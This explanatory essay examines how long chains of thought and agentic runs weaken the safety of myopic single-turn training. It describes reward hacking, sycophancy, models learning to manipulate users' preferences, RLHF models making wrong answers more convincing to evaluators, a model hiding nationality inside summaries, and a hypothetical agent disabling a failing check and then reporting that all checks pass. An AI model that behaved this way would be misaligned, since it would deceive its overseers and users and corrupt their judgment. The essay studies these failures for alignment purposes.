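# How long reasoning and agentic runs weaken the protection of single-turn training

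## What single-turn training is meant to prevent

In single-turn training, each response from an AI assistant receives its own rating, and that rating alone determines whether similar responses become more or less likely. The standard method for training chat assistants works roughly this way. This helps with safety because training gives the assistant no reason to change a person now so that the person will give better ratings in later conversations. The extent of this protection depends on how much one response can contain. A response used to be a few paragraphs, but it can now include thousands of words of reasoning, hundreds of uses of software tools and hours of work, all rated once at the end.

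### Rewards, policies and horizons

In reinforcement learning, a model acts, a *judge* (a person, model or program) gives the action a numerical score called the *reward*, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring actions become more frequent. The model's *policy* is how likely it is to take each possible action in each situation. For a language model, the situation is the conversation so far and the action is the text it writes next.

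Human judges are slow, so developers usually train a second model, called a reward model, to predict their verdicts. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, describe the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. The reward model learns to score responses so that the difference between two scores predicts which response people will pick. In the common Bradley–Terry version, if response A scores a and response B scores b, the probability that people prefer A is 1 / (1 + e^(b − a)). Equal scores give a 50% chance, and a one-point lead gives about 73%. Developers then train the assistant to produce high-scoring responses, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model.

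In many tasks rewards arrive again and again, and the algorithm has to weigh later ones against the present one. The usual quantity to maximize is a discounted sum:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward for the current step, r₁ the reward for the next, and γ a number between 0 and 1. The *horizon* is how many steps ahead a reward can be and still affect what training reinforces. It is long when γ is close to 1 and shrinks to a single step when γ = 0, because every term after r₀ vanishes. In *myopic training*, γ = 0, so each step is reinforced only by its own reward. A *step* is whatever stretch of behaviour training treats as one unit. In single-turn training the step is a *rated turn*, meaning everything the model does between a request and the one rating that covers it.

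### How changing a person can pay

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who has health problems. She asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that request and order fast food. Suppose developers trained the assistant to maximize Alice's future satisfaction, and soothing her worries about her health produces more satisfaction than constantly encouraging her to eat well. The best policy for that objective is to soothe her and order the fast food. Alice ends up content and rates the assistant highly, even though this outcome might have horrified her when she made the original request.

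This is an *influence incentive*, meaning that the behaviour that earns the most reward changes the preferences or beliefs of the person judging. A second example from Carroll and colleagues, part of a formal model of changing preferences, shows why the horizon matters. A system can expose Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob dislikes them, so the first exposure earns a reward of −100, but it also turns him into a conspiracy theorist, so each later exposure earns +100. The total reward is −100 after one step, 0 after two and +100 after three. For any horizon longer than two steps, the policy with the highest total reward is to influence Bob.

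A system can learn to influence its users without anyone intending it to. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, describe a recommender system scored on how well it predicts clicks. The system can improve its score by predicting better, or by changing its audience until the people left are easier to predict. They point out that training on human feedback has the same loophole, since one way to satisfy people's preferences is to change them.

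When the horizon is cut to one step, the first exposure still carries a penalty of 100, but the hundreds in later rewards no longer count in its favor. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) made an early case for myopic reinforcement learning on these grounds. It also acknowledged that the human giving the ratings then has to know which present actions will turn out well, which limits how inventive the system can be. *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2022) likewise describes shorter horizons as a way to keep a recommender system from learning to shift its users' tastes, on the theory that slow changes do not show up over short periods.

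Removing a system's incentive to change people's preferences is weaker than forbidding it to change them. Krueger and colleagues note that a myopic system may still change them incidentally. The system also has no incentive to keep preferences fixed. They think this lack of incentive is often for the best, because good arguments and evidence should be able to change people's minds.

They also found that making an agent myopic can take more than setting the discount rate γ to zero. In one test, an agent played a prisoner's dilemma against its own past self. Defecting increased its reward in the present round, while cooperating increased its reward only in the next. A myopic agent should always defect, but some learning algorithms cooperated. In particular, the long-term incentive could come back when the researchers added an outer loop that trained several learners in parallel and periodically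 replaced the weakest with copies of the strongest. Each learner was optimizing for the present round, but the outer loop selected on results accumulated over many rounds. Any process that selects on longer-run results can undo the protection, even when γ is zero.

### The exception: influence that pays within the turn

Myopic training does not protect against influence that takes effect before the rating arrives. An answer can earn a high rating by flattering or misleading the judge. The best-studied case is *sycophancy*, the tendency to affirm a user's stated or implied view even when it conflicts with the facts or with sound judgment. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose a method of myopic training but state that it cannot solve sycophancy. They count sycophancy as single-step *reward hacking*, in which one undesired action earns a high reward. Their method addresses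 multi-step reward hacking, which needs at least two steps, each necessary but not sufficient alone. The essay *Open Problems with Myopia* gives the extreme example of an agent that maximizes only immediate approval and still has an incentive to modify its overseer's brain chemistry.

Training can amplify sycophancy even when later turns don't affect the reward. In the idealized training that Shapira and colleagues analyse, training multiplies the probability of each response by e^(βr), where r is the response's reward and β is the strength of the optimization, then rescales the results to add up to one. In an invented example, a model agrees with a user's false belief half the time, and the reward model scores agreement one point higher than correction. With β = 1, agreement rises from 50% to about 73%. If the starting model almost never agreed with the error, the same training would add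 little agreement.

To test how often real reward models favour agreeing with a user's mistake, researchers took factual questions and added a wrong suggestion from the user. For each question, they generated 64 responses that endorsed the error and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with public reward models. Agreement scored higher on average on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. The researchers then drew several answers per prompt from an ordinary model and kept the highest-scoring one. As the number of draws grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the others.

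Human ratings themselves seem to lean less toward agreement. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three public collections of human comparisons and measured how often people preferred the more agreeable response, minus how often they preferred the less agreeable one. The gap was 10.6 percentage points in one collection, 8.6 in another and 1.5 in the third, and it was often largest where agreement was appropriate, for instance because the user was right. Where users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the gap varied sharply between collections. It was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on an open website, and −2.3 in Community Alignment, which recruits annotators across five countries to study diverse values. The lean therefore depends heavily on who is judging and what they have been asked to judge.

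Replacing people with an automated judge does not by itself remove the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model against automated judges whose grading criteria stressed values such as supportiveness and empathy. The model showed 2.95 percentage points more inappropriate agreement than when the criteria played those values down. The researchers had picked these values because they seemed likely to increase such agreement. Randomly chosen values increased it in some cases and reduced it in others.

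Some sycophancy may not come from ratings. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) notes that earlier work found sycophancy in models trained only to predict text, but that the finding did not replicate on OpenAI's models of that type.

### Lasting changes and distorted judgments

Carroll and colleagues use the term "cognitive state" for anything that affects how a person evaluates the system, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. The term covers both Alice's new attitude to food and a user's brief pleasure at a compliment, but these influences affect ratings at different times. A lasting change in what someone wants can raise every later rating, and a short horizon removes the incentive to pursue those later gains. A distorted judgment raises the current rating, even if the person's preferences stay the same, so training with a short horizon can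 still reward it.

Myopic training can still reinforce responses that have lasting effects. A response that persuades the judge of something false may earn a high rating today and leave the false belief in place for years. Training will reinforce that response for its rating, with the lasting belief as a by-product. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) treats preference change as natural and sees the danger in large or rapid shifts driven mainly by the system, especially those that leave the person worse off. It proposes limiting both the shift in any single step and the total shift over time. The total needs its own limit because many small shifts, each acceptable alone, can add up to a large one. A short horizon removes the reward for planning such a sequence, but the shifts can still add up without planning.

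Alice rates her own assistant, but in much of RLHF a paid annotator rates someone else's conversation. Carroll and colleagues observe that the direct incentive is then to influence the annotator. Users then encounter any habits the model learned this way.

### Myopic training and myopic thinking

Myopic training describes which rewards shape a model, not what the model thinks about. Farquhar and colleagues note that myopically trained agents can still have policies that work over long periods, much as models trained to predict one token at a time produce coherent paragraphs. *Open Problems with Myopia* distinguishes myopic training from myopic cognition and holds that the training may produce the cognition but is not enough to guarantee it.

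A reward does not determine why a model earns it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes a well-known case in which researchers rewarded an agent for collecting a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run to the right rather than to seek the coin. *Scheming AIs* (2023) applies the same reasoning to how far into the future a model's goals extend. Reinforcement learning makes highly rewarded actions more likely but leaves open which objectives, if any, form inside the model. A model could acquire a goal that extends far beyond training and still earn high rewards in every turn, because doing so keeps training from changing that goal.

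In a toy problem from *Open Problems with Myopia*, pressing a button earns an agent +1 in the present episode and −10 in the next. An agent that doesn't press it gives up reward now for more reward later. Myopic training discourages this, because the agent misses a point each time. But it neither rewards nor removes long-range planning that doesn't reduce reward in the current turn.

### Why the length of a turn matters

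Ordinary chatbot training is already close to myopic. Carroll and colleagues classify standard RLHF as myopic if each response counts as a single action, because training generally optimizes the rating of the next response and not of the whole conversation. The MONA paper likewise says that chatbot training amounts to myopic optimization of human approval, since people typically rate individual responses and training raises those ratings. Developers have therefore had much of the protection without adding anything.

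Single-turn training protects against incentives that lie beyond the rated turn. This protection shrinks as developers fit more reasoning and action into each turn, because a plan that once had to span several separately rated responses can now be completed before a single rating, and training can then reward the whole plan. *Scheming AIs* uses "episode" for the span that training directly pressures a model to optimize, and raises the related worry that if episodes are long, models whose goals end with the episode can behave much like models with long-term plans.

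In Bob's case, when the three exposures are spread over three separately rated turns, the first earns −100 and myopic training discourages it. If all three instead happen within one turn that is rated only at the end, and the material reaches Bob before he rates, he is already a conspiracy theorist when he gives the rating. The reward then doesn't reflect the objection he would have made at the start.

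## What counts as one step

A developer could call both versions of Bob's case myopic, because in each one a reward counts only for the turn it rates, but only one version protects him. The label means little unless the developer also says what unit the horizon is measured in.

For a language model, one step could be as small as a *token* (a word or piece of a word) or as large as a series of conversations. Suppose a user asks an assistant to find the cause of a software fault. The model writes 30,000 tokens of reasoning, commands and explanation, calls tools 40 times and delivers a report. The user gives one rating, and training applies it to everything the model wrote. The user makes four more similar requests that week and rates each result separately. Whether this training is myopic depends on which unit counts as one step.

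| Unit taken as one step | Steps in the example | Is the training myopic in this unit? |
|---|---|---|
| Token | 30,000 per request | No. The first token gets credit for a rating that arrives 30,000 tokens later. |
| Response (the text up to the next tool call, or the final report) | 41 per request | No. The first response gets credit for a rating that arrives after the 41st. |
| Rated turn (here, the whole agentic run) | 1 per request | Yes. Only the turn's own rating counts. |
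| Series of conversations | 1 for the whole week | Yes. Training does not look even as far as the end of this unit. |

In a chat without tools, each rated turn is a single response, so calling the training myopic causes little confusion. With tools, the model can act, read what happened and act again before anyone rates it, so one rated turn can contain several responses.

### One action or thousands of actions

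Researchers describe reinforcement learning on language models in two standard ways. In one, the prompt is the situation, the whole response is a single action, and the rating is the reward. This is called a contextual bandit, after the slot machine, because one pull has no effect on the next. There is no later step to discount, so training is myopic by construction.

In the other description, every token is an action, and the situation is the prompt plus the text so far. The reward is zero until the last token, when the rating arrives. There is no discounting (γ = 1), so the rating counts as much for the first token as for the last. Described this way, the same training is as far-sighted as it can be within the response.

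The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) leans toward the first description. In its account, instruction tuning updates the model token by token, teaching it to predict the next token of example answers, while RLHF works on whole responses, showing the model which are better and which to avoid. The second description is also accurate, because the model still writes one token at a time and RLHF still works by changing the probabilities of tokens.

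Carroll and colleagues class standard RLHF as myopic when each response is one action. When they instead treat each token as a step, they compare it to an objective they call "final reward", in which a person judges everything at the end, from whatever state of mind they have reached by then. They admit that this second reading is a stretch, because it treats every additional token as a chance to shift the reader's opinion. It does seem strained for a two-sentence reply, but it is more natural for a long report, where the opening pages affect how a reader takes the rest.

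### How one final reward reaches every token

The two descriptions lead to the same changes in the model. The usual algorithms, called *policy-gradient* methods, estimate how small changes in the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, would affect the average reward. They then adjust the parameters to increase it.

Let P be the probability that the model writes a particular response, and R the rating of that response. The average reward J is the sum of P × R over all possible responses. Write ∇ for the rate of change as the parameters vary. Since R is fixed for a given response, only P varies, and a standard identity gives ∇P = P × ∇ log P. The result is

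∇J = E[R × ∇ log P]

where E is the average over responses that the model itself writes. Developers can therefore estimate the formula by sampling responses and collecting ratings. It treats the whole response as one action.

The model writes the response token by token, so P is a product of token probabilities, p₁ × p₂ × … × p_T, where T is the number of tokens. The logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, so the same formula becomes

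∇J = E[R × (∇ log p₁ + ∇ log p₂ + … + ∇ log p_T)]

This is the formula for the token-level description without discounting, and the same R multiplies every term. Developers usually subtract an average rating from R first, so that training makes better-than-average responses more likely and worse ones less likely. If responses to a prompt average 0.6 and one of them is rated 0.9, each of its tokens receives a credit of 0.3.

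Most of those tokens had little to do with the rating, so their credits cancel out over many samples, while credits for choices that affect the rating do not. Suppose a model opens half its reports with what went well and half with what went wrong. The opening gets no rating of its own, but reports that open with successes average 0.8 at the end and the others average 0.4. If p is the probability of opening with successes, the gradient on its log-odds is p(1 − p) × (0.8 − 0.4), which is 0.1 at even odds. Because the gradient is positive, training makes that opening more common, whether those reports describe better work or the opening merely makes the judge more favorable.

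Tool calls do not interrupt this process. The probability of a tool's result does not depend on the model's parameters, so only the model's own tokens contribute to the gradient. A search query from the first minute of a run gets the same credit as the last word of a report finished six hours later.

Some algorithms spread credit less evenly. They train a second network to predict the final rating from an unfinished response, then credit each token roughly according to how much the prediction rises or falls after it. A token that barely changes the prediction gets almost no credit. But because the network predicts the final rating, an early move that raises the expected rating still earns credit.

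### Discounting within turns and between them

The discounted sum in the usual definition of reinforcement learning has a single discount rate, which hides the difference between looking ahead inside a turn and looking ahead to later turns. Two rates make it visible. Let δ apply to each token between an action and the end of its own turn, and let γ apply to each further turn. If the current turn earns the rating R₁, the next turn R₂ and so on, then a token with n more tokens to come in its turn receives the credit

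δⁿ × (R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …)

Standard single-turn training amounts to δ = 1 and γ = 0, so every token in the turn receives R₁ in full and no reward from later turns. The training is therefore myopic across turns, though it still credits each token for its effects later in the same turn.

Setting δ = 0 would make the model myopic within turns as well, but then only the last token would receive any credit, and the model would learn nothing about how to write the rest. A milder discount has the same problem to a lesser degree. With δ = 0.999, a decision made 5,000 tokens before the end keeps less than 1% of its credit. The success of long reasoning often depends on an early choice of approach, so developers have good reason to keep δ at or near 1.

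Setting γ above zero would extend training to whole conversations. Carroll and colleagues consider a version in which users rate every response and training adds up the ratings over the conversation, so later ratings count explicitly. In another version, users give one rating to the whole conversation when it ends. γ can then stay at zero, because training treats the whole conversation as one long turn.

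The same thing happens when developers replace three short turns with one long turn. An action that used to receive only R₁ now receives the full rating for everything that follows, even though γ is still zero.

### Intuitive and incentivized episodes

Developers can be wrong about where the unit they train on ends, so *Scheming AIs* separates two meanings of "episode". An *intuitive episode* is a natural-looking stretch of activity that ends in a reward and that the developers have decided to call an episode, such as a game of chess or a conversation with a user. An *incentivized episode* is the stretch of time over which training directly pressures the model to care about the consequences of an action. Its length depends on how late a consequence can occur and still affect the updates to the model. It may be much shorter than the training run, but it cannot be longer, because no update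 can respond to something that happens after training ends.

The two often coincide because developers tend to give the reward when the intuitive episode ends and then reset the environment, so that nothing the model did can affect the next episode. If the reset is incomplete, for instance because files from one request are still there during the next, whether the two coincide depends on the algorithm.

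*Scheming AIs* uses the prisoner's dilemma from Krueger and colleagues to show why. Simple policy-gradient methods learn to defect, which makes each round a separate incentivized episode. Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the reward that follows each action, sometimes cooperated about 90% of the time. An agent that usually cooperates tends to start each round with the benefit of having cooperated in the round before. That benefit counts toward the estimate for the agent's next action, which is usually to cooperate, so the estimate for cooperating ends up too high.

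Treating each token as an episode can be misleading even when the model is only learning to predict text, because it wrongly suggests that nothing in training rewards looking further ahead. A transformer, the standard design for language models, reuses the internal results it computed at earlier tokens when it predicts later ones. Training therefore pushes it to do some work at each token that helps only with later predictions.

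The boundary of the incentivized episode can also be unclear. Suppose a training process counts the gold coins an agent collects in ten minutes. A model that wants coins forever might collect more in that time than a model that wants them only until the ten minutes end, perhaps because the simpler goal leaves more capacity for finding coins. Training would then favour the goal with no time limit, although no update depends on anything after the ten minutes. *Scheming AIs* still counts this episode as ten minutes long but acknowledges that a precise definition is hard to give.

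Causal dependence is a more useful test here than the name of the unit. In the software example, the incentivized episode is the whole run, because the first command can affect the rating at the end of the run, and the update to that command depends on the rating. This is true even though a developer might think of each message as an episode because each one has a clear beginning and end.

### Steps bounded by the environment

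Farquhar and colleagues define a step differently in their paper on MONA. A step ends when a reward arrives or when the environment responds with something the model could use in deciding what to do next, such as a tool result. An essay that a model writes in one go is a single step, whatever its length. The software fault investigation, with its 40 tool calls, has 41 steps but only one rating.

By this definition, ordinary training on an agentic run is not myopic, since a reward at the end reinforces actions many steps earlier. Standard chat training is myopic because each rating covers a single response. A developer who moves from chat to agents can therefore keep the rule of one rating per request and still end up with training that is no longer myopic.

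Farquhar and colleagues give a practical reason for putting the boundary there. They suspect that a sequence of actions with responses in between is harder to evaluate than a single step of similar length, because the sequence branches and each action can depend on the responses before it. Someone judging a long run sees only one path and may not know what the model would have done if a tool had returned something else, whereas someone judging an essay can read the whole action. Early steps can also undermine the evaluations of later ones, and they can lead into unfamiliar situations where the judge's sense of good work is less reliable. The researchers add that a single step is also hard to evaluate when it is very long or very consequential.

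The choice of unit also determines how to classify reward hacking. Suppose the model disables a failing check at its fifth tool call, reports at the end that all checks pass, and needs both actions to earn a high rating. If each response is a step, this is multi-step reward hacking. Myopic training over those steps would discourage it, because the fifth call would no longer get credit from the final rating. But if the whole rated turn is one step, the same behavior is a single undesired action with a high reward, and myopia between turns does not discourage it.

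By this definition, a model reasoning without tools can write 20,000 tokens of thought and then an answer in one step, as long as it receives no outside input or reward along the way. Training that is myopic over such steps can still reward planning inside the chain of thought.

### Bob's case in numbers

The conspiracy example comes from a formal model that Carroll and colleagues call a *dynamic reward Markov decision process*, or DR-MDP. An ordinary Markov decision process has states of the world, actions, probabilities that each action leads to each next state, and one reward function that scores what happens. A DR-MDP adds cognitive states for the person, and each cognitive state θ has its own reward function R_θ. An action can change the person's cognitive state as well as the world, so it can change which reward function applies.

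Bob has two cognitive states, natural and influenced. At each step the system either shows him conspiracy theories, which leaves him influenced, or does nothing, which leaves him natural. Besides the scores of −100 and +100 for exposure, the model includes scores for inaction, which are +10 from natural Bob and −100 from influenced Bob. Because of the +10, influence has to score higher than inaction, not just above zero.

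Carroll and colleagues call such a case normatively ambiguous, meaning that no policy is best according to every cognitive state the person could reach. Natural Bob wants the system never to show him the material, while influenced Bob wants it always shown. To define a best policy, someone has to choose which Bob's preferences to use. The table compares constant exposure with constant inaction, starting from natural Bob.

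| Steps | Bob scores each step as it begins | Bob scores everything at the end | Bob's original standard scores everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 against 10 | 100 against 10 | −100 against 10 |
| 2 | 0 against 20 | 200 against 20 | −200 against 20 |
| 3 | 100 against 30 | 300 against 30 | −300 against 30 |

When Bob scores each step as it begins, exposure over H steps earns 100(H − 2) and inaction earns 10H, so exposure still earns more when H is at least 3. If the system makes one exposure per turn and training is myopic between turns, exposure earns −100 for the turn and inaction earns 10, so the system leaves Bob alone. If three exposures fit into one turn, and the reward for the turn is the sum of Bob's reactions along the way, exposure earns 100 and inaction earns 30, so the system influences him.

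A larger penalty from Bob would only delay the result. If he penalized the first exposure by 1,000 instead of 100, influence would still increase the total reward from the 13th step. Rating thirteen turns separately would protect him, but a single turn with room for thirteen exposures would not. Carroll and colleagues consider whether natural Bob should increase his penalty with the horizon so that influence never raises the total. They answer that influenced Bob could then inflate his own scores, and the contest would never end.

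When Bob scores everything at the end, the length of the horizon no longer matters. One exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he then gives that exposure 100, whereas inaction would have scored 10. Influencing him is rewarded within a single step, and the horizon can't be any shorter than that. A rating at the end of an agentic run is closer to this case than to a running total of reactions, because the judge usually forms a view after reading the finished work.

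The end-of-turn result assumes that one exposure is enough to change Bob. Suppose instead that it takes three, and that Bob rates at the end of each turn. With one exposure per turn, he is still his natural self when he gives the first rating, so the system earns −100 and training discourages the attempt. With three exposures in one turn, he has changed by the time he rates, so the system earns 300, compared with 30 for inaction. The longer turn creates the incentive here because it lets the system finish changing Bob before he gives a rating.

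Using Bob's original standard throughout removes the incentive in every row of the table, but only because he starts out natural. If he were already a conspiracy theorist when his preferences were recorded, the best policy by that standard would be to keep him one, and to turn him back into one if a chance event changed his mind.

We also can't tell from the numbers whether an influence is bad. Carroll and colleagues use the same structure and rewards for an example in which Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and an AI trainer decides whether to nudge her to exercise. She dislikes the nudge when tired but wants it when energized. Many people would side with natural Bob and energized Diana, although the two cases are mathematically identical. *Constructive Alignment* concludes more broadly that once preferences can change, alignment is underdetermined until someone decides which preferences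 count. It notes that existing methods already make this choice implicitly. Learning from a person's demonstrations favours their early preferences, while RLHF favours their later, retrospective judgments.

### Long horizons hidden in the reward

A system that takes one step at a time, with γ = 0, can still work toward distant results if its reward measures them. Carroll and colleagues give the example of YouTube, which in 2016 chose videos by how long they would keep a user watching during the session. The system chose each recommendation separately, without explicit planning, but the length of a session also depends on every video that follows, including those the system itself will recommend.

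Repeated retraining turns this into long-range optimization. The developers train a model to predict the session's watch time after each possible recommendation, and the system always picks the video with the highest prediction. The developers then retrain the model on the data from those choices, and the cycle repeats. Retraining measures how well the current policy does over a whole session, and picking the highest prediction improves on that policy. Policy iteration, a classic method for finding the best long-run policy, alternates these two steps.

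In an invented example of this cycle, video A holds a user for 10 minutes, after which they leave. Video B holds them for 2 minutes, but they stay for a second video, either C for 20 minutes or D for 4. At first the system follows B with D nine times out of ten, so sessions that start with B average 7.6 minutes and the predictor scores A higher. The predictor also learns that C holds users longer than D, so the next version always follows B with C. As long as the system still tries B occasionally, the new data show sessions of 22 minutes, and the version after that starts with B. The system now gives up 8 minutes on the first video to gain 20 on the second, even though each choice simply went to the video with the highest prediction.

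Carroll and colleagues prove that this cycle converges on the best long-horizon policy if the predictions are accurate enough. They suggest treating the longest horizon in a recommender's metrics as its effective horizon. Real systems fall short of the ideal because long-term effects are hard to predict, audiences change, and platforms filter and reorder recommendations for other reasons. Carroll and colleagues say nobody has yet studied how much these complications weaken the effect.

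A chat assistant could acquire a hidden horizon in the same way. Suppose a developer trains a reward model to predict, from one response, whether the user will still be subscribing in three months. The developer uses this prediction as the rating for each turn, and retrains the reward model on the behaviour of each new version of the assistant. Each response still has its own rating, and γ between turns is still zero. But the rating now reflects what happened over the following months, so responses that make users dependent on the assistant could score well.

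Rewarding a step for its predicted consequences is different from rewarding it for its actual ones. *Scheming AIs* does not extend the incentivized episode to consequences that a judge only predicts, though it notes that a perfect forecaster would produce the same updates as the real outcomes. Farquhar and colleagues also let the judge look ahead when rating a step, provided the rating does not use observed consequences of the action. A reward model trained on subscription renewals would break that condition.

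## Planning for the rating inside a long chain of thought

A reasoning model is a language model trained to work through a problem in writing before it answers. This writing, called the *chain of thought*, can run to tens of thousands of tokens. During training, the judge usually rates only the answer that follows, but the chain is part of the same turn, so a high rating reinforces it too. A chain can be reinforced because it helped the model find the right answer, or because it helped the model work out what the judge would approve.

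### How a rating for the answer trains the reasoning

An *outcome reward* is a reward for the final result alone. Typically, the model attempts the same problem several times, writing a chain of thought and an answer each time, and the judge scores only the answers. As in any rated turn, every token of an attempt shares the credit, including reasoning that the judge never saw.

Let R(a) be the rating of answer a, and P(a | c) the probability that the model gives answer a after writing the chain of thought c. The value of a chain is the average rating of the answers it leads to:

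V(c) = Σ P(a | c) × R(a)

where the sum runs over all possible answers. Over many attempts, training favours chains with a high V. Nothing in V depends on whether the chain is honest, logically sound or even readable. Unless developers reward those qualities separately, they count only when they change the answer in a way that changes the rating.

Suppose a model answers a question about a company's finances eight times. In two of the chains of thought, it rechecks a doubtful figure. In two others, it leaves the figure alone and looks for wording that will stop the reader from questioning it. The judge rates these four answers 0.8 and the other four 0.5. Training therefore reinforces the rechecking and the evasive wording equally.

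### What extended reasoning adds to a single answer

A model that answers at once delivers its first draft, but a model with a chain of thought can write a draft, criticize it and write another. Only the version it delivers affects the rating. This makes *within-turn planning* possible, which means choosing early parts of a rated turn for their effect on the rating at its end. For example, a model asked to assess a business plan could draft a blunt assessment and a warm one, predict from the user's proud tone that the user would prefer the warm one, and decide to open with the plan's strengths and leave out its cash-flow problem.

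Shapira and colleagues found that picking the draft a reward model scores highest can increase sycophancy when the reward favours agreement. A reasoning model can make a similar selection by itself, using its own guess about how the judge will rate each draft instead of a reward model's score.

Suppose a model considers several drafts in its chain of thought and submits the one it expects the judge to rate highest. If the drafts' ratings follow a bell curve, the best of two is on average about 0.6 standard deviations above the mean, the best of four 1.0, the best of ten 1.5 and the best of a hundred 2.5. Extra drafts therefore bring diminishing returns. The model also has to guess the ratings, so its gain is multiplied by the correlation between its guesses and the judge's ratings. With a correlation of 0.5, choosing among ten drafts gains about 0.8 standard deviations. A model that predicted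 the judge perfectly would gain more than that from only four drafts, so knowing the judge well can help more than thinking for longer.

### When better and better-looking answers earn the same rating

While reasoning, a model can make its answer better by catching an arithmetic error, or make it only look better by deciding to leave out an embarrassing test result. Many other choices could do either. For example, putting the main finding first helps a busy reader, but it can also push a problem to the last page, where the reader may miss it. A judge who sees only the finished answer often can't tell whether such a choice made the answer better or only made it look better.

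For answers that are simply right or wrong, let q be the share that are right, t the share of right answers that the judge approves, and f the share of wrong answers that the judge approves. The overall approval rate is

qt + (1 − q)f

Training on approval rewards the model for raising q, the share of its answers that are right, which is what the developers want. It also rewards the model for raising f, the share of its wrong answers that the judge approves. Suppose half the answers on a hard task are right, and the judge approves 80% of the right answers and 50% of the wrong ones, for an overall approval rate of 65%. Raising q by 10 percentage points would then raise approval by 3 points, while raising f by 10 points would raise it by 5.

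A model that learns to convince the judge also has less to gain from learning to be correct. Once the judge approves 70% of wrong answers, raising the share of correct answers by 10 percentage points raises approval by only 1 point. A program that checks answers against a known solution avoids most of this problem because it approves almost no wrong answers. The problem is worst when no such check exists and the judge has little time.

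Selecting among drafts doesn't have to be harmful, though. Suppose a draft's rating is the sum of its real quality and its polish, which vary independently along bell curves. Picking the highest-rated draft then improves both on average, in proportion to how much each contributes to the variance in ratings. The gain is mostly polish when the judge can barely tell good work from bad, and becomes mostly real quality as the judge gets more discerning.

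### Wrong answers that became more convincing

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) measured how ordinary training on human ratings affects correctness and approval. The models had about 7 billion parameters and gave either an answer with an argument or a program, without a long private chain of thought.

In the first task, the model answered questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. The researchers trained one version of the model with a reward model built from human judgments of similar arguments, and another with a general reward model built from Chatbot Arena votes. In the second task, which was programming, they gave a reward of 1 if a program passed the two simplest tests for the problem, because a pilot study had shown that human evaluators mostly wrote a few simple tests.

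The researchers then asked people to judge answers from before and after training without telling them which was which. The 35 evaluators hired for the reading task had three minutes per answer. The 10 computing and engineering students hired for the programming task had ten minutes per answer and could run the code. Evaluators earned a bonus for correct judgments.

| Task and training reward | Rise in human approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
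|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. In the formula above, f rose by 18 to 24 points while q hardly changed. The evaluators spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they were not putting in less effort.

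After training, the reading model made up more plausible evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The programming model wrote more tangled code, so evaluators relied on their own tests, which the faulty programs often passed. In one example, a program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of them and usually failed the evaluator's first test.

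Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness. Those models got more answers right, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the imperfect reward caused the misleading answers, rather than reinforcement learning in general. The evaluators worked under tight time limits and might have done better with much more time. Still, the study shows that a model can learn to convince its judges without any extended reasoning.

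### Strange reasoning that pays off at the end

On a 2025 podcast hosted by Daniel Filan, David Lindner, a co-author of the MONA paper, suggested that odd text in a reasoning model's chain of thought could be a multi-step reward hack. The text might do nothing useful when the model writes it but help the model get a high reward at the end, which is often the only point where developers give one. Lindner said research on this possibility was at a very early stage. The MONA experiments, which gave the model no hidden scratchpad, did not test it.

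Calling the hack multi-step fits awkwardly with the MONA paper's definition of a step, under which a chain of thought written without tools is part of one step. The description requires dividing the chain into smaller pieces, which is reasonable if the worry is about detection. A sentence in the middle of a chain can look meaningless or harmless, and a reader would have no grounds for marking it down without knowing how it affects the final answer.

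Developers could respond by rating the chain as well as the answer, but Lindner expected this to have a drawback. If they reward chains for looking good, the odd text might disappear while the model keeps encoding the same information in ordinary-looking sentences. He compared this to an experiment in the MONA paper in which a model summarized loan applications and later made decisions from its own summaries. Nationality helped predict which decision would be rewarded, but the researchers penalized any mention of it. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model encoded the applicant's nationality in the summaries without mentioning it, so changing only the nationality on an application could change the decision.

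A model can plan without writing the plan down. In 2025, Anthropic's interpretability researchers examined the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it wrote rhyming couplets. Before the model began the second line, they found activity representing words that could end it, such as "rabbit". When they suppressed that word, the model wrote a line that led to a different rhyme. The model wrote nothing about its plans, which covered only a few words and had nothing to do with pleasing a judge. Still, the finding means that a model can prepare the end of a sentence without showing this in its chain of thought, and cutting the chain short would not remove that ability.

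### Reasoning about the grader

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 describes cases from early in training in which the model speculated about a grader (an automated judge) that nobody had mentioned. In one, a user asked it to schedule a social-media post for a business. While deciding whether to add a signature, the model reread the instructions and listed four things that "the grader" would probably check. In this case, satisfying the imagined grader was nearly the same as satisfying the user, since both required following the instructions closely.

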